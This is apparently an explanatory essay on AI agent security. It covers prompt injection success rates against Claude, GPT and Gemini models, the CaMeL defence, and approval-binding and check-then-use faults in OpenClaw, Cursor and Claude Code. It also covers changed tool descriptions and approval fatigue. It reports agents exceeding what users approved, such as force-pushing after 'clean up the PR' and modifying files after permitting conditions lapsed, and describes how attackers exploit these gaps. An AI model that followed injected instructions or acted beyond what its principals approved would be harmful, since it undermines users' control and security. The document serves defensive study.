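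Part of the change comes from a fallback to an older model. When a classifier meant to stop misuse for cyberattacks intervenes, some requests to the newer models go to Opus 4.8, which is easier to fool. The stronger attacker succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1, always through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed many requests, quite possibly the ones that Fable 5.1 would have found hardest to handle safely. The 57 per cent figure also describes the system people actually use, which includes the fallback. Some attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without the fallback.

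Fable 5.1 did better on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Most of its failures were in graphical interfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models have also improved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers, though it trailed Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November.

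Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. When VentureBeat compared disclosures in February, OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but no attack success rates by setting or by number of attempts, and Google had published only relative improvements for Gemini 3. The later numbers come mostly from Anthropic, a competitor. On the July benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5 per cent against Muse Spark, compared with 2.0 per cent against Anthropic's Opus 5. In September, the lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2 per cent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

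Gemini's 9.2 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0 per cent are not comparable, because the September benchmark contains new attacks and scenarios. Opus 5's score more than doubled between the two versions. Comparisons within one version are better but still imperfect. The testers reached other companies' models through public services that may have had extra safeguards, which would make Anthropic's lead look smaller than it is. Models that had been targets in Gray Swan's competitions look worse because they face attacks tailored to them. Anthropic marked one such model's result as not comparable in July and left such models out in September.

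### Whether the problem can be solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* states the optimistic view in its title. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reports a similar view from Boris Cherny of Anthropic, that the success rate "drops to ~0" when a resistant model, probes and auto mode are combined. Layering is a good approach because an attack has to get past both the probes, which act on what enters the model, and the classifier, which acts on the calls that leave it. Fable 5.1 repeated the result in September, when no attack succeeded in 110 browser scenarios with auto mode on.

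OpenAI had taken the opposite view in December 2025, writing that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved and comparing it to scams and social engineering. On this view, some attacks will always succeed against a model that reads text written by strangers, as some scams do against people, and attackers will keep looking for ones that work.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's result covers a particular collection of attacks, while OpenAI's claim covers every attack that anyone might invent. No number of tests without a successful attack can refute OpenAI's claim. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the dangers a browser agent meets, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They were not a random sample. For the September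 test, Anthropic generated the attacks by testing them on Opus 4.7, an older model, and then applied them to the newer ones.

Low attack success rates may not hold against stronger attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. The stronger Shade attacker similarly undermined Opus 5's coding score within about two months. But that test didn't use auto mode, so it doesn't show that the full set of layers would have failed.

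During ordinary browsing, a fraudster who hides the same text in thousands of emails or pages will now probably succeed only rarely against the best protected models. The risk is higher when a determined attacker studies a particular firm, or when an agent runs on a cheaper model or without the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues note that even a low success rate matters when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. That rate may be acceptable for summarising web pages, but it is a poor reason to let an agent pay any account without restriction.

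A defence can reduce the attack success rate to zero by blocking everything, so judging it also requires knowing how much useful work the agent still completes.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before the agent reads

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures whether an agent completes the user's task and whether an attacker gets what they want. It has 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 629 security tests that combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. It is a limited test of injection because it covers only agents that call tools and because developers already know the published attacks.

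*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called CaMeL and tests it on AgentDojo. CaMeL limits what a model can change if it follows an injected instruction, rather than trying to make the model less likely to follow one. It does this by separating the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted text.

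Suppose the owner asks a CaMeL assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. A planning model, which sees this request and a list of tools but none of the emails, writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. Because the program is fixed before any email is read, an email that asks for last year's accounts cannot add a step that sends them.

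The program still has to get an account number from a free-form email. To do this, the interpreter calls another model, which reads the email but has no tools and can only return a value in the format the program specifies. An injection may make this model return the wrong account number, and CaMeL doesn't prevent this.

The interpreter tracks where the number came from by labelling every value with its source and who may see it. Anything computed from a value inherits its label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy written in ordinary code. A firm's policy might allow payments only to accounts that came from the user or the firm's own supplier records. An account number labelled as coming from an email would fail this check, and the system would refuse the payment or ask the owner. Another policy might let a confidential document go only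 to people who already have access to it.

CaMeL's protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. With it, the agent completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and processed nearly three times as much text. In return, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues can prove that certain things won't happen, whatever the injected text contains, a guarantee that no measured success rate can provide. But the proof depends on the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool. If the payment policy checks the amount but not the payee, CaMeL can enforce it correctly and still let money go to a thief.

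The harder cases are tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. If the owner says "follow the supplier's onboarding guide", the planning model has to write a plan without seeing the steps in the guide. AgentDojo includes tasks like this, such as carrying out the actions requested in an email, and CaMeL does badly on them. Letting the planner read the guide would remove the protection. Agents that work through a graphical interface have a similar problem, because they often have to look at a page before they can choose what to click.

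CaMeL also does little about false information that never reaches a restricted tool. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains lies or an injection, the summary may be wrong, and the user may act on it.

The invoice is an intermediate case because the steps don't depend on the email, but the account number does. A strict policy will therefore also block an honest first payment to a new supplier. If the system asks the owner each time, the owner may start approving out of habit. But because the interpreter has kept the label, the approval screen can show that the account number came from an email and doesn't match any supplier record, which gives the owner a reason to call and check.

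## Approvals that do not cover what is executed

Suppose the owner phones the supplier, confirms the account number and approves the payment. The request now comes from the owner's task, so the first premise holds. The second premise, that the approval covers the exact operation that runs, can still fail even if nothing changes after the click. The software may record a broader approval than the owner gave, or it may not show the owner everything it is about to run, as with the hidden argument that made a payment repeat every month.

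### What an approval can fix

Suppose the firm's assistant pays bills by running a small program that reads a file of payments and sends them to the bank. The owner approves a one-line command that gives the program's name and its arguments, including the name of the payments file. The command may leave out the folder, and running it in last month's folder would send last month's payments again. It may also leave out the machine, which matters if the firm has one computer for testing and another with access to the real bank. The program also takes settings from its environment, the background configuration that surrounding software supplies, and one of these might determine which of the firm's accounts the money leaves. If the assistant instead calls the bank's payment service directly, the most important facts are the recipient and the amount.

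Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call in seven parts: the chain of people and programs behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session, and evidence of where the request came from. A binding can record any or all of these parts. If an approval records only the operation, such as "may send payments", the model is left to fill in most of the others.

Checking an approval at the moment of execution doesn't help if the approval leaves out a fact the check needs. Santos-Grueiro built three small test services that checked approvals in the same indivisible step as the change. In one version, each approval carried only a number showing whether it was current, and the services accepted current approvals that belonged to other changes. In four of the six test cases, the other change had the same target and operation as the requested one, so recording those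 two facts would not have been enough. Santos-Grueiro then added the whole effect of the change to each approval, including a digest, which is a short fingerprint that differs if the request's contents differ. This took 30 lines of code, and the services then refused the mismatched approvals in all six cases.

### Seventeen fixed advisories

Santos-Grueiro's 17 advisories show which facts real products left out. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each case needed a vendor's notice or an entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the notice or entry had to name a fixed version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or policy allowed. The rules excluded cases where software had merely misread the structure of a command. Four advisories that a reader could reasonably classify either way were also excluded. An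 AI agent that independently applied the same rules agreed with 18 of the 21 inclusion decisions, so the total depends a little on judgement.

Thirteen of the 17 cases concern OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on its user's computers. Two concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and two concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the 12 cases where nothing changed after approval, the missing or mismatched fact was a command's arguments in four, the program, the folder and the machine in two each, and the environment and a plugin's version in one each.

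An OpenClaw operator can control several machines through one gateway. According to *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, an approval to run a command on one machine did not record which machine it was for, so it could also work on another. A clean-up approved for a test server could have run on the live server. Version 2026.2.23 stores the machine's identity with the approval and blocks the command on any other machine.

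Another OpenClaw fault involved wrappers, which are programs that start other programs. A user might choose "allow always" for a harmless command inside a wrapper. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) explains that OpenClaw could save the approval for the wrapper, so a different command inside the same wrapper could later run without a prompt. That approval was much broader than the user intended. The fix makes the approval record the inner program.

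In both Claude Code cases, approval for one thing could be applied to another. In the first, the user approved a plugin at a fixed version, but Claude Code could fetch newer code from a branch with the same name. It now compares the fetched version with the approved one. In the second, the user had trusted one folder, but Claude Code could apply that trust to a different folder and run commands from its settings. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected. Version 2.1.84 checks that the link between the two folders is genuine.

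Some of these faults were minor. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* describes an approved request that could run again with different environment settings. This affected uncommon set-ups that relied on approvals to guarantee exactly what ran. The entry rates the fault 2.0 out of 10 for severity, while the machine fault scored 6.9.

Six of the 12 fixes make the software check, before it acts, that the request matches what the user approved. Four make a standing approval record more, and two make the approval screen show more. OpenClaw's developers often added one detail at a time to what approvals record. In February they made "allow always" record the program inside a wrapper, but that approval could still cover the same program with different arguments until version 2026.8.1. Approvals to run a command recorded the machine from February, but standing approvals for file transfers did not until 2026.8.1.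 It would be safer to record the whole request from the start and then decide which parts may vary.

Developers who look only for races will miss faults like these. In five of the 17 cases, something changed after approval, and vendors filed four of those five under the standard category for races. They filed none of the other 12 under it.

OpenClaw's higher count does not show that it is six times as risky as Cursor. OpenClaw may have had more of these faults than other products, or more people may have looked for them and its developers may have published more of what they found. The sample also could not include faults that nobody has reported or fixed.

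### What agent toolkits connect to an approval

Many developers use a toolkit's approval software instead of writing their own, so every agent they build with it uses the toolkit's binding between approval and action. In October 2026, Santos-Grueiro examined several toolkits, including LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. LangChain's documentation describes a newer mode than the one Santos-Grueiro tested.

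| Software | Version | What the software uses or checks |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, default mode | 1.4.4 | The decision's position in a list |
| LangChain, per-call mode | 1.4.6 or later | An identifier for the request to approve that call |
| OpenHands SDK | 1.47.0 | One confirmation for all pending actions |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | The call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
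| Claude Code | Documentation of October 2026 | Where a file path leads, checked again when the file opens |

LangChain's default mode matches approval answers to requested actions by their position in a list, so the answers must come back in the same order as the requests. Suppose an agent asks to pay one invoice and cancel another, and the owner approves the payment but rejects the cancellation. If the approval app returns those answers in the wrong order, LangChain cancels the second invoice and leaves the first unpaid. In per-call mode, each answer carries the identifier of its request. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

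An identifier alone does not guarantee that the agent follows the owner's decision. LangChain lets a developer write a rule for which calls need review, such as payments above 500 euros. The rule runs again when the agent resumes after the owner's answer. If it gives a different result the second time, the call can run even though the owner rejected it. LangChain therefore tells developers to write rules that always give the same result for the same call, which excludes rules based on the time of day.

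A binding can also leave unspecified how many times a call may run. In per-call mode, if an app sends several answers together and one is invalid, the calls with valid answers can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the calls a second time. A firm whose owner approved a 600-euro payment would then pay 1,200 euros. LangChain advises developers to check the answers before sending them, or to send them one at a time.

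Of the four products, the OpenAI toolkit binds an approval most closely to an ordinary tool call, because changing the arguments changes the fingerprint. Claude Code's file path check covers a different fact, so the table doesn't rank the products by security. Developers can also add their own checks to any of them. Santos-Grueiro found that OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, doesn't state what a one-time approval covers, so users can't tell what a click permits.

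### Standing approvals and tired users

A standing approval can cover many actions and still specify exactly which ones it permits. If the owner always allows payments of up to 700 euros each month to one supplier, software can check every proposed payment against that rule. Santos-Grueiro accepts an "allow always" rule as authority for a particular effect if the rule's recorded scope covers the operation's full input. The OpenClaw wrapper failed this test because the saved rule was broader than the user had intended.

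Users also create very broad rules on purpose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) to run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which were almost as broad because interpreters run whatever code they receive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely.

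If a user always allows the agent to run Python, and the agent writes a Python script that deletes a customer database, the rule covers the script. The deletion was technically approved, and there was no fault in the binding. But the user never considered deleting the database, and may not have realised that a rule about Python could permit it, so the approval is very weak evidence that they wanted the database deleted.

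People approve nearly all prompts, so the obvious remedy of narrower rules and more prompts may not help much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate of 93 per cent in March 2026, and the company reported 97 per cent in August. These rates don't show that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless.

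A better test uses requests that people should refuse. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the usual account of prompt fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many harmless requests. Part of it may instead reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even near the start.

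The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it used the study to argue for replacing most approval prompts with auto mode, its automated check. But the catch rate is so low that the bias would have to be very large for ordinary prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

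Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had caught six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have stopped very few more. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest standing rules, such as blanket permission for Python, so that the commands those rules would have allowed reach the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the controlled study's because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

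The classifier can also misjudge what a user has approved. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had already consented. For example, when a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. Fingerprint matching rules out this mistake, but it can't determine what a vague instruction was meant to allow.

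### Amount and payee in payments

European payment law has a much stricter rule for a narrower kind of action. When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and requires the authentication code to be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a code for 600 euros to the supplier won't work for 6,000 euros, or for 600 euros to someone else.

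The regulation also permits some standing approvals. A customer can authenticate once to put a payee on a trusted list, or to set up a series of equal payments to the same payee. Banks can let online payments of up to 30 euros through without fresh authentication until the payments reach a limit on their total value or number. Like "allow always", these exceptions give up some exactness for convenience, but they still limit the payee, the amount or the number of payments, while a blanket rule for Python has no comparable limits.

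Article 5 protects the owner if the executed payment differs from the one shown on the screen, but not if a prompt injection in an email has put a stranger's account on that screen.

Payment schemes for agents have adopted a similar idea. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. In the announced version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price. A user who will be away can sign an intent mandate, which lets the agent make a purchase that meets conditions such as a maximum price. The mandates are meant to provide a standard way for the user's delegation to reach the payment service, which Surapani and colleagues found was missing.

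The cart mandate is close to the rule in Article 5, while the intent mandate is a signed standing approval. The signature makes it hard for anyone to alter the conditions or deny having agreed to them, but it doesn't ensure that the conditions match what the user wants. If a user signs for "a flight to Tokyo under 1,500 dollars" and forgets to specify the date, a flight in the wrong month satisfies the mandate.

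### Exact requests that people cannot judge

Ensuring that the software runs exactly what was approved may seem pointless if the person approving can't understand the request. Someone who approves a long shell command without knowing what it does has agreed to it only in a very weak sense, even if the software runs that exact command. This objection is hard to dismiss because most of the professional testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command.

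An exact binding can't make an uninformed approval informed, as the objection says, but without one even an expert's careful approval can fail. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) described an OpenClaw fault in which the approval screen shortened very long commands while the software kept the full text to run. An expert could have understood every word on the screen and still approved something harmful in the hidden part. In February, OpenClaw had already fixed a similar fault in which the screen left out some of a command's arguments.

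An exact record of the request also lets a better-qualified colleague decide whether to approve it, or a policy reject it automatically. If the request is approved, the software runs only what was checked.

People seem to engage more with requests they can understand. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that users read plans, though it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some probably preferred another approach. But a plan such as "remove the old customer records" doesn't specify which records the agent will remove, and the person approving the command that does specify them may not be able to understand it.

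Payments largely avoid this problem because an amount and a payee are exact and easy to understand. Designers can look for similar facts about other actions. For example, "Delete 340 customer records from the live server, with no backup" is much easier to judge than the command that would do it. Ordinary software should work out these facts from the call itself, because a description written by the agent could repeat something an attacker had told it. Software can do this for a request to delete particular records, but it often can't predict every effect of an arbitrary script, so it is safer to limit which files, machines and accounts the script can reach.

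## Files, records and tools that change between check and use

Even when an approval records a request exactly, what the request refers to can change. For example, a colleague might edit the firm's address book while a payment is waiting. The third premise, that the target is still the same object in the relevant state, depends on things outside the request that other people and programs keep changing while the agent works.

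### The classic race

Programmers knew about this fault long before AI agents existed. Suppose a program with wide permissions writes files for ordinary users, and one user asks it to write to a file named "report". The program checks that the user may write to "report", then opens "report" and writes. If somebody makes that name refer to a system file between the two steps, the program writes to a file that the user has no right to change. Unlike Hardy's compiler, this program checks the user's own authority, but for a different file from the one it changes.

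*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition of a race from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger on file access.

The classic remedy is for the program to open the file once, then check it and write to it through the handle that the operating system returns. The handle refers to that particular file, so later changes to the file's name don't affect which file the program uses. Lilienthal and Hong list other remedies, including locks that briefly keep everyone else out and tools that search source code for places where something could intervene between a check and a use.

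A handle determines which file the program will use, but another program may still change the file's contents. Handles also normally close when the program that opened them stops. An agent's run that is saved in a database overnight can't keep a handle open, so when the run resumes, the software has only what it saved, which is often just the file's name.

### Longer gaps between check and use

In an ordinary program, the check and the use are usually a tiny fraction of a second apart. An agent takes longer because the model has to process a file between the tool call that reads it and the one that changes it. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average of 1.77 seconds between such calls. If a person has to approve the second call, the gap can last for hours.

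If colleagues change a shared list of payments once a day on average, at random times, the chance that a change falls within a given gap of 1.77 seconds is about one in 49,000, and the chance during a four-hour wait is about 15 per cent. The classic race was mainly a worry about attackers because accidental changes in such a short gap were so unlikely. When approval takes hours, a colleague doing ordinary work can easily change the list between check and use.

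*Mind the Gap*, from August 2025, was the first study of these races in agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, removed those about prompt injection and those that needed fewer than two tool calls, and kept the other 66 as a new benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench. They read the reference solution to each task, looking for a call that reads something, such as an inbox or a calendar, and a later call that relies on it being unchanged. They judged 56 of the 66 tasks open to a race.

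Tasks qualify easily, though, because most useful ones involve looking something up and then acting on it. Paying a bill stored in a file qualifies even if no one ever edits the bill.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second was a monitor that compared the agent's calls with a list of risky pairs of tools and stopped the run when it found a match. It caught only 14 per cent of the vulnerable plans because it relied on descriptions of the tools and did not consider the user's request. The third merged risky pairs into single tools, which removed the pause between them. Together, the three defences cut the gap between check and use from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but the share of runs containing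 a vulnerability fell only from 12 to 8 per cent.

The 12 per cent describes what happened when the agent ran, while the 56 tasks out of 66 (85 per cent) come from a human judgement about reference solutions, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain exactly how they counted the 12 per cent. The monitor did the detecting in the combined test, and 14 per cent of 55 vulnerable plans is about 8 runs out of 66, or 12 per cent, so the figure is probably the share of runs that the monitor caught, with most of the vulnerable ones uncounted. If so, the count fell from eight runs to five, which is very weak evidence that the defences help. Both figures also count openings for a race, not wrong effects.

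The shorter gap is the more reliable result, but merging tools won't help every task. Merging two tools saves time because the model no longer reads the first result before making the second call. An assistant that has to find an account number in an invoice can't skip that step. Merging also can't remove the wait when a person has to approve the second call. The merged tools still left a gap of 0.08 seconds, so the check and the use were not atomic.

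Newer models could shorten the gap themselves by rereading a file just before changing it, but Santos-Grueiro's tests suggest that they don't do this reliably. In 14 runs per model, the instructions allowed a change only while certain conditions held, and one of them stopped holding without notice to the agent. The agent could have discovered this with tools it already had. GPT-5.6 Sol made the change anyway in 8 of 14 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma 4 31B in 13.

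### Whether it is still the approved target

After an approval, a name in the request may now refer to a different object. It may also refer to the same object, but with new contents. Or the object may be the right one, but the approved change would now overwrite someone's newer work. In each case, it helps to ask whether this is still the target that was approved.

If a name leads to a different object than it did at approval, the approval usually no longer applies, unless the owner meant the name rather than the object. For example, an owner who approves a payment to "the supplier" on Monday may want it to reach whatever account the supplier uses on Friday. If the supplier has changed banks in between, using Monday's account number would send the money to a closed account. But an owner who telephoned to confirm an account number meant that number. The software can't determine which the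 owner meant from the approval click alone, so it should stop and ask the owner when the account has changed.

When a target's contents change, it is harder to judge whether it is still the same target. A folder of invoices is still the same folder after another invoice arrives. But a person who approves running a script has approved the instructions in it, so rewriting them leaves very little of the approved target except its name.

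An approved write can delete work that was added to the file after the owner approved it. The file and the new text are still the ones the owner approved, so a check that looks only at the target will pass, even though the write now has a different effect.

In five of the advisories in Santos-Grueiro's review, something changed after approval. Two of these involve names, two involve contents, one involves a policy, and none involves newer work.

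### Names that lead to another program or folder

An OpenClaw operator could approve a command that identified a program only by its short name. The computer finds such a program by looking through a list of folders called the search path. If the search path changed after the approval, the same name could start a different program. GitHub's *GHSA-Q399-23R3-HFX4* (2026) rates this fault as high severity. Since version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw has worked out the program's full location at approval and run the program only from there.

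Even a full path only names a program, so an ordinary update can replace the program stored there without affecting the approval. Most people probably want this, because they wouldn't expect a command they approved today to need approval again after an overnight update.

The other fault about names concerned the folder in which a command runs. Operating systems allow links, which look like folders but lead to other folders. OpenClaw compared the folder's name with the approved text but did not determine where that name led until the command ran. According to GitHub's *GHSA-MWCG-WFQ3-4GJC* (2026), redirecting a link between the check and the run could make the command run in a different folder. Version 2026.2.25 blocks an approved command from running in a folder that is a link.

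An ordinary folder can also lie inside a linked one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27545* (2026) describes a fault in which redirecting a parent link made the command run in a different folder while the displayed path stayed the same. The fix, which GitHub's *GHSA-F7WW-2725-QVW2* assigns to the next release, makes OpenClaw record the command, folder, agent and session in a fixed plan at approval. OpenClaw also rejects any path with a parent link that someone could redirect.

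Rejecting links is cruder than recording where each one leads and checking later that it still leads there. Some legitimate commands that use links will now fail. But developers can easily implement a refusal correctly, and the user can give the real folder instead.

### Approved files with new contents

An OpenClaw operator could also approve a command that ran a script, and somebody could rewrite the script before it ran. The command would still match the approved one word for word. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), the developers tied approvals to the script's contents on 7 March 2026, but only for a small set of script-running programs. A review the next day found that the fix missed two others, Bun and Deno. On 9 March the developers released what the entry calls a complete fix, which compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval. Four days later, GitLab's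 *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reported the same fault in more script runners. A later release, 2026.3.11, fixed those.

The developers were adding programs to a list, and any program not on it had no protection. The software would be safer if it refused any command when it couldn't work out which file the command would run, although this would also block some harmless commands.

Even a reliable snapshot covers only the file it was taken from. The firm's bill-paying program reads its payments from a separate file. If someone adds a payment to that file after the owner approves the run, the snapshot still matches because the program hasn't changed. To prevent this, a developer has to know that the payments file matters and snapshot it too.

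Snapshots also block well-meant edits. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the script after the owner approves it, the owner has to approve the script again, because the software has no good way to distinguish a correction from sabotage.

The Cursor code editor had a similar fault in how it handled tool servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent. A project can include a configuration file that lists each server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor prompted the user to approve each server once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name, so a later change to the command did not trigger a new prompt. In a shared project, anyone with permission to edit the files could change the command, and the change would reach the other developers when they next synchronised their copies.

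The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the fault's severity 7.2 out of 10. Cursor released a fix thirteen days after the researchers reported it. When the researchers tested the fix, any change to an entry, even an added space, led to a new approval prompt.

Prompting the user over an added space is stricter than necessary, but comparing the exact text is simple and dependable, whereas a rule about which edits matter could be wrong. The extra prompts cause little disruption because developers seldom change these entries, though they would cause far more for a file that people edit all day.

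The official record lists this fault under command injection, a category for software that lets unsafe text into a command. It was the only one of the five faults that its vendor did not file as a race.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, found stale contents in the software that runs language models. This software can save work by keeping an indexed cache of processed text that several customers share. After an interruption, the index still listed text that the software had never finished writing to the cache. A second customer's request then relied on the missing text, and in all ten runs the model produced a valid tool call that named the first customer. The researchers did not execute the calls. Binding an approval to the exact call would not have helped, because the call contained the wrong name before anyone could approve it.

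### A queued action under a stricter policy

In the remaining advisory, the rules changed while the target stayed the same. OpenClaw could queue an action before delivering it to one of the operator's machines. If the operator tightened the rules on which commands that machine could run, an action already in the queue could still go through under the old rules. GitHub's *GHSA-WJ55-88GF-X564* (2026) rates this as low severity. Version 2026.3.22 checks the current rules when it delivers the action.

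Here the third premise was true and the fourth was false, because the target was right but the permission was no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro points out that the fix also leaves a short gap, because it checks the rules at delivery and the machine carries out the action a little later.

### Tools that change after a user accepts them

A user who connects an agent to a tool server usually accepts the tools based on their descriptions. The model also reads those descriptions whenever it decides which tool to use and how. Invariant Labs warned in its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) that a server can change a description after the user has accepted the tool. The security firm called this a "rug pull" and compared it to software packages that turn malicious after people start relying on them. The new description can contain hostile instructions.

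Invariant Labs recommended pinning, in which the agent's software stores a fingerprint of each tool's description and checks the description against it before using the tool. Developers can now do this with an add-on. *MCP-Scan*, one of the defences surveyed in *MCP-DPT* (2026), checks tool descriptions against trusted versions before an agent runs. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews some of the methods researchers have proposed for servers to authenticate their tool definitions and prove their own identity.

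The ordinary software that connects agents to tools has changed less. In March 2026, almost a year after the warning, *MCP-38* (2026) reported that this software still did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. In July, *ChainWatch* (2026) found no built-in way to detect such a change and noted that the protocol does not require a log of tool calls. Without a log, it is hard to tell afterwards which description the model was following. Cursor's fix can miss these changes because it compares the entry that starts a server with the approved one, and a server can change its tool descriptions while that entry stays the same.

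A late July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) may help a little, because a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to another. A security team that inspects the list should therefore see the same tools as everyone else, although the list can still change from one day to the next.

A more basic limit is that pinning a tool's description doesn't stop the tool's behavior from changing. An approved payment tool could keep its name, description and arguments but start sending the money elsewhere. *MCP-38* includes cases where a server's code changes, or its address leads to a different server, while the tool looks the same from outside. If the tool is a package on the user's own computer, pinning the exact version solves most of this. If it runs on somebody else's server, the user can't inspect the code and has to trust the server's operator.

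Tool makers change descriptions as they correct mistakes and add features. An agent that relies on an outdated description may call the tool wrongly, so refusing every change is not a good solution. When a description changes, the user should see the old and new wording together, including any part that the model reads but the screen normally hides.

### Newer work that an old approval overwrites

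Zhang and colleagues also studied a coding agent with several sessions working on the same files. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. While that change waited, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version of the file. The software then released the first session's change after confirming that the user, file path, kind of operation and permission version were valid. Because it did not check the file's version, the old change overwrote the new one.

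Nobody had withdrawn the first approval or done anything wrong. Only one of the eight live trials met all the conditions for this test, so the result shows that such a loss can happen but not how often.

Zhang and colleagues then tied each approval to the version of the file it was given for, and compared the two designs on 300 scripted cases. In 160, a newer version had appeared since the approval. In 40 the file had not changed, and in the other 100 someone had approved the write again after the change. The original design carried out all 300 writes and destroyed newer work in the first 160. The version check blocked those 160 and allowed the other 140.

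The perfect score was easy to achieve because each case only requires comparing two numbers, but it does show that the check can work without blocking valid approvals. In a further 4,000 simulated cases with varied timing, the original design overwrote newer work 1,502 times. The version check prevented all of these losses and blocked no valid writes.

Zhang and colleagues argue that no time limit on approvals works well. A short limit rejects the approval of somebody who took time to read the request, and a long one gives a colleague plenty of time to save a newer version. A version check works after any delay, provided that the comparison and the write happen as a single atomic operation.

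If someone changes a file and then changes it back, its fingerprint is the same as before but its version number is higher. This makes no difference for a script, because the instructions are the same. But if someone has made a payment from an account and then reversed it, the owner might well want to know before approving anything else.

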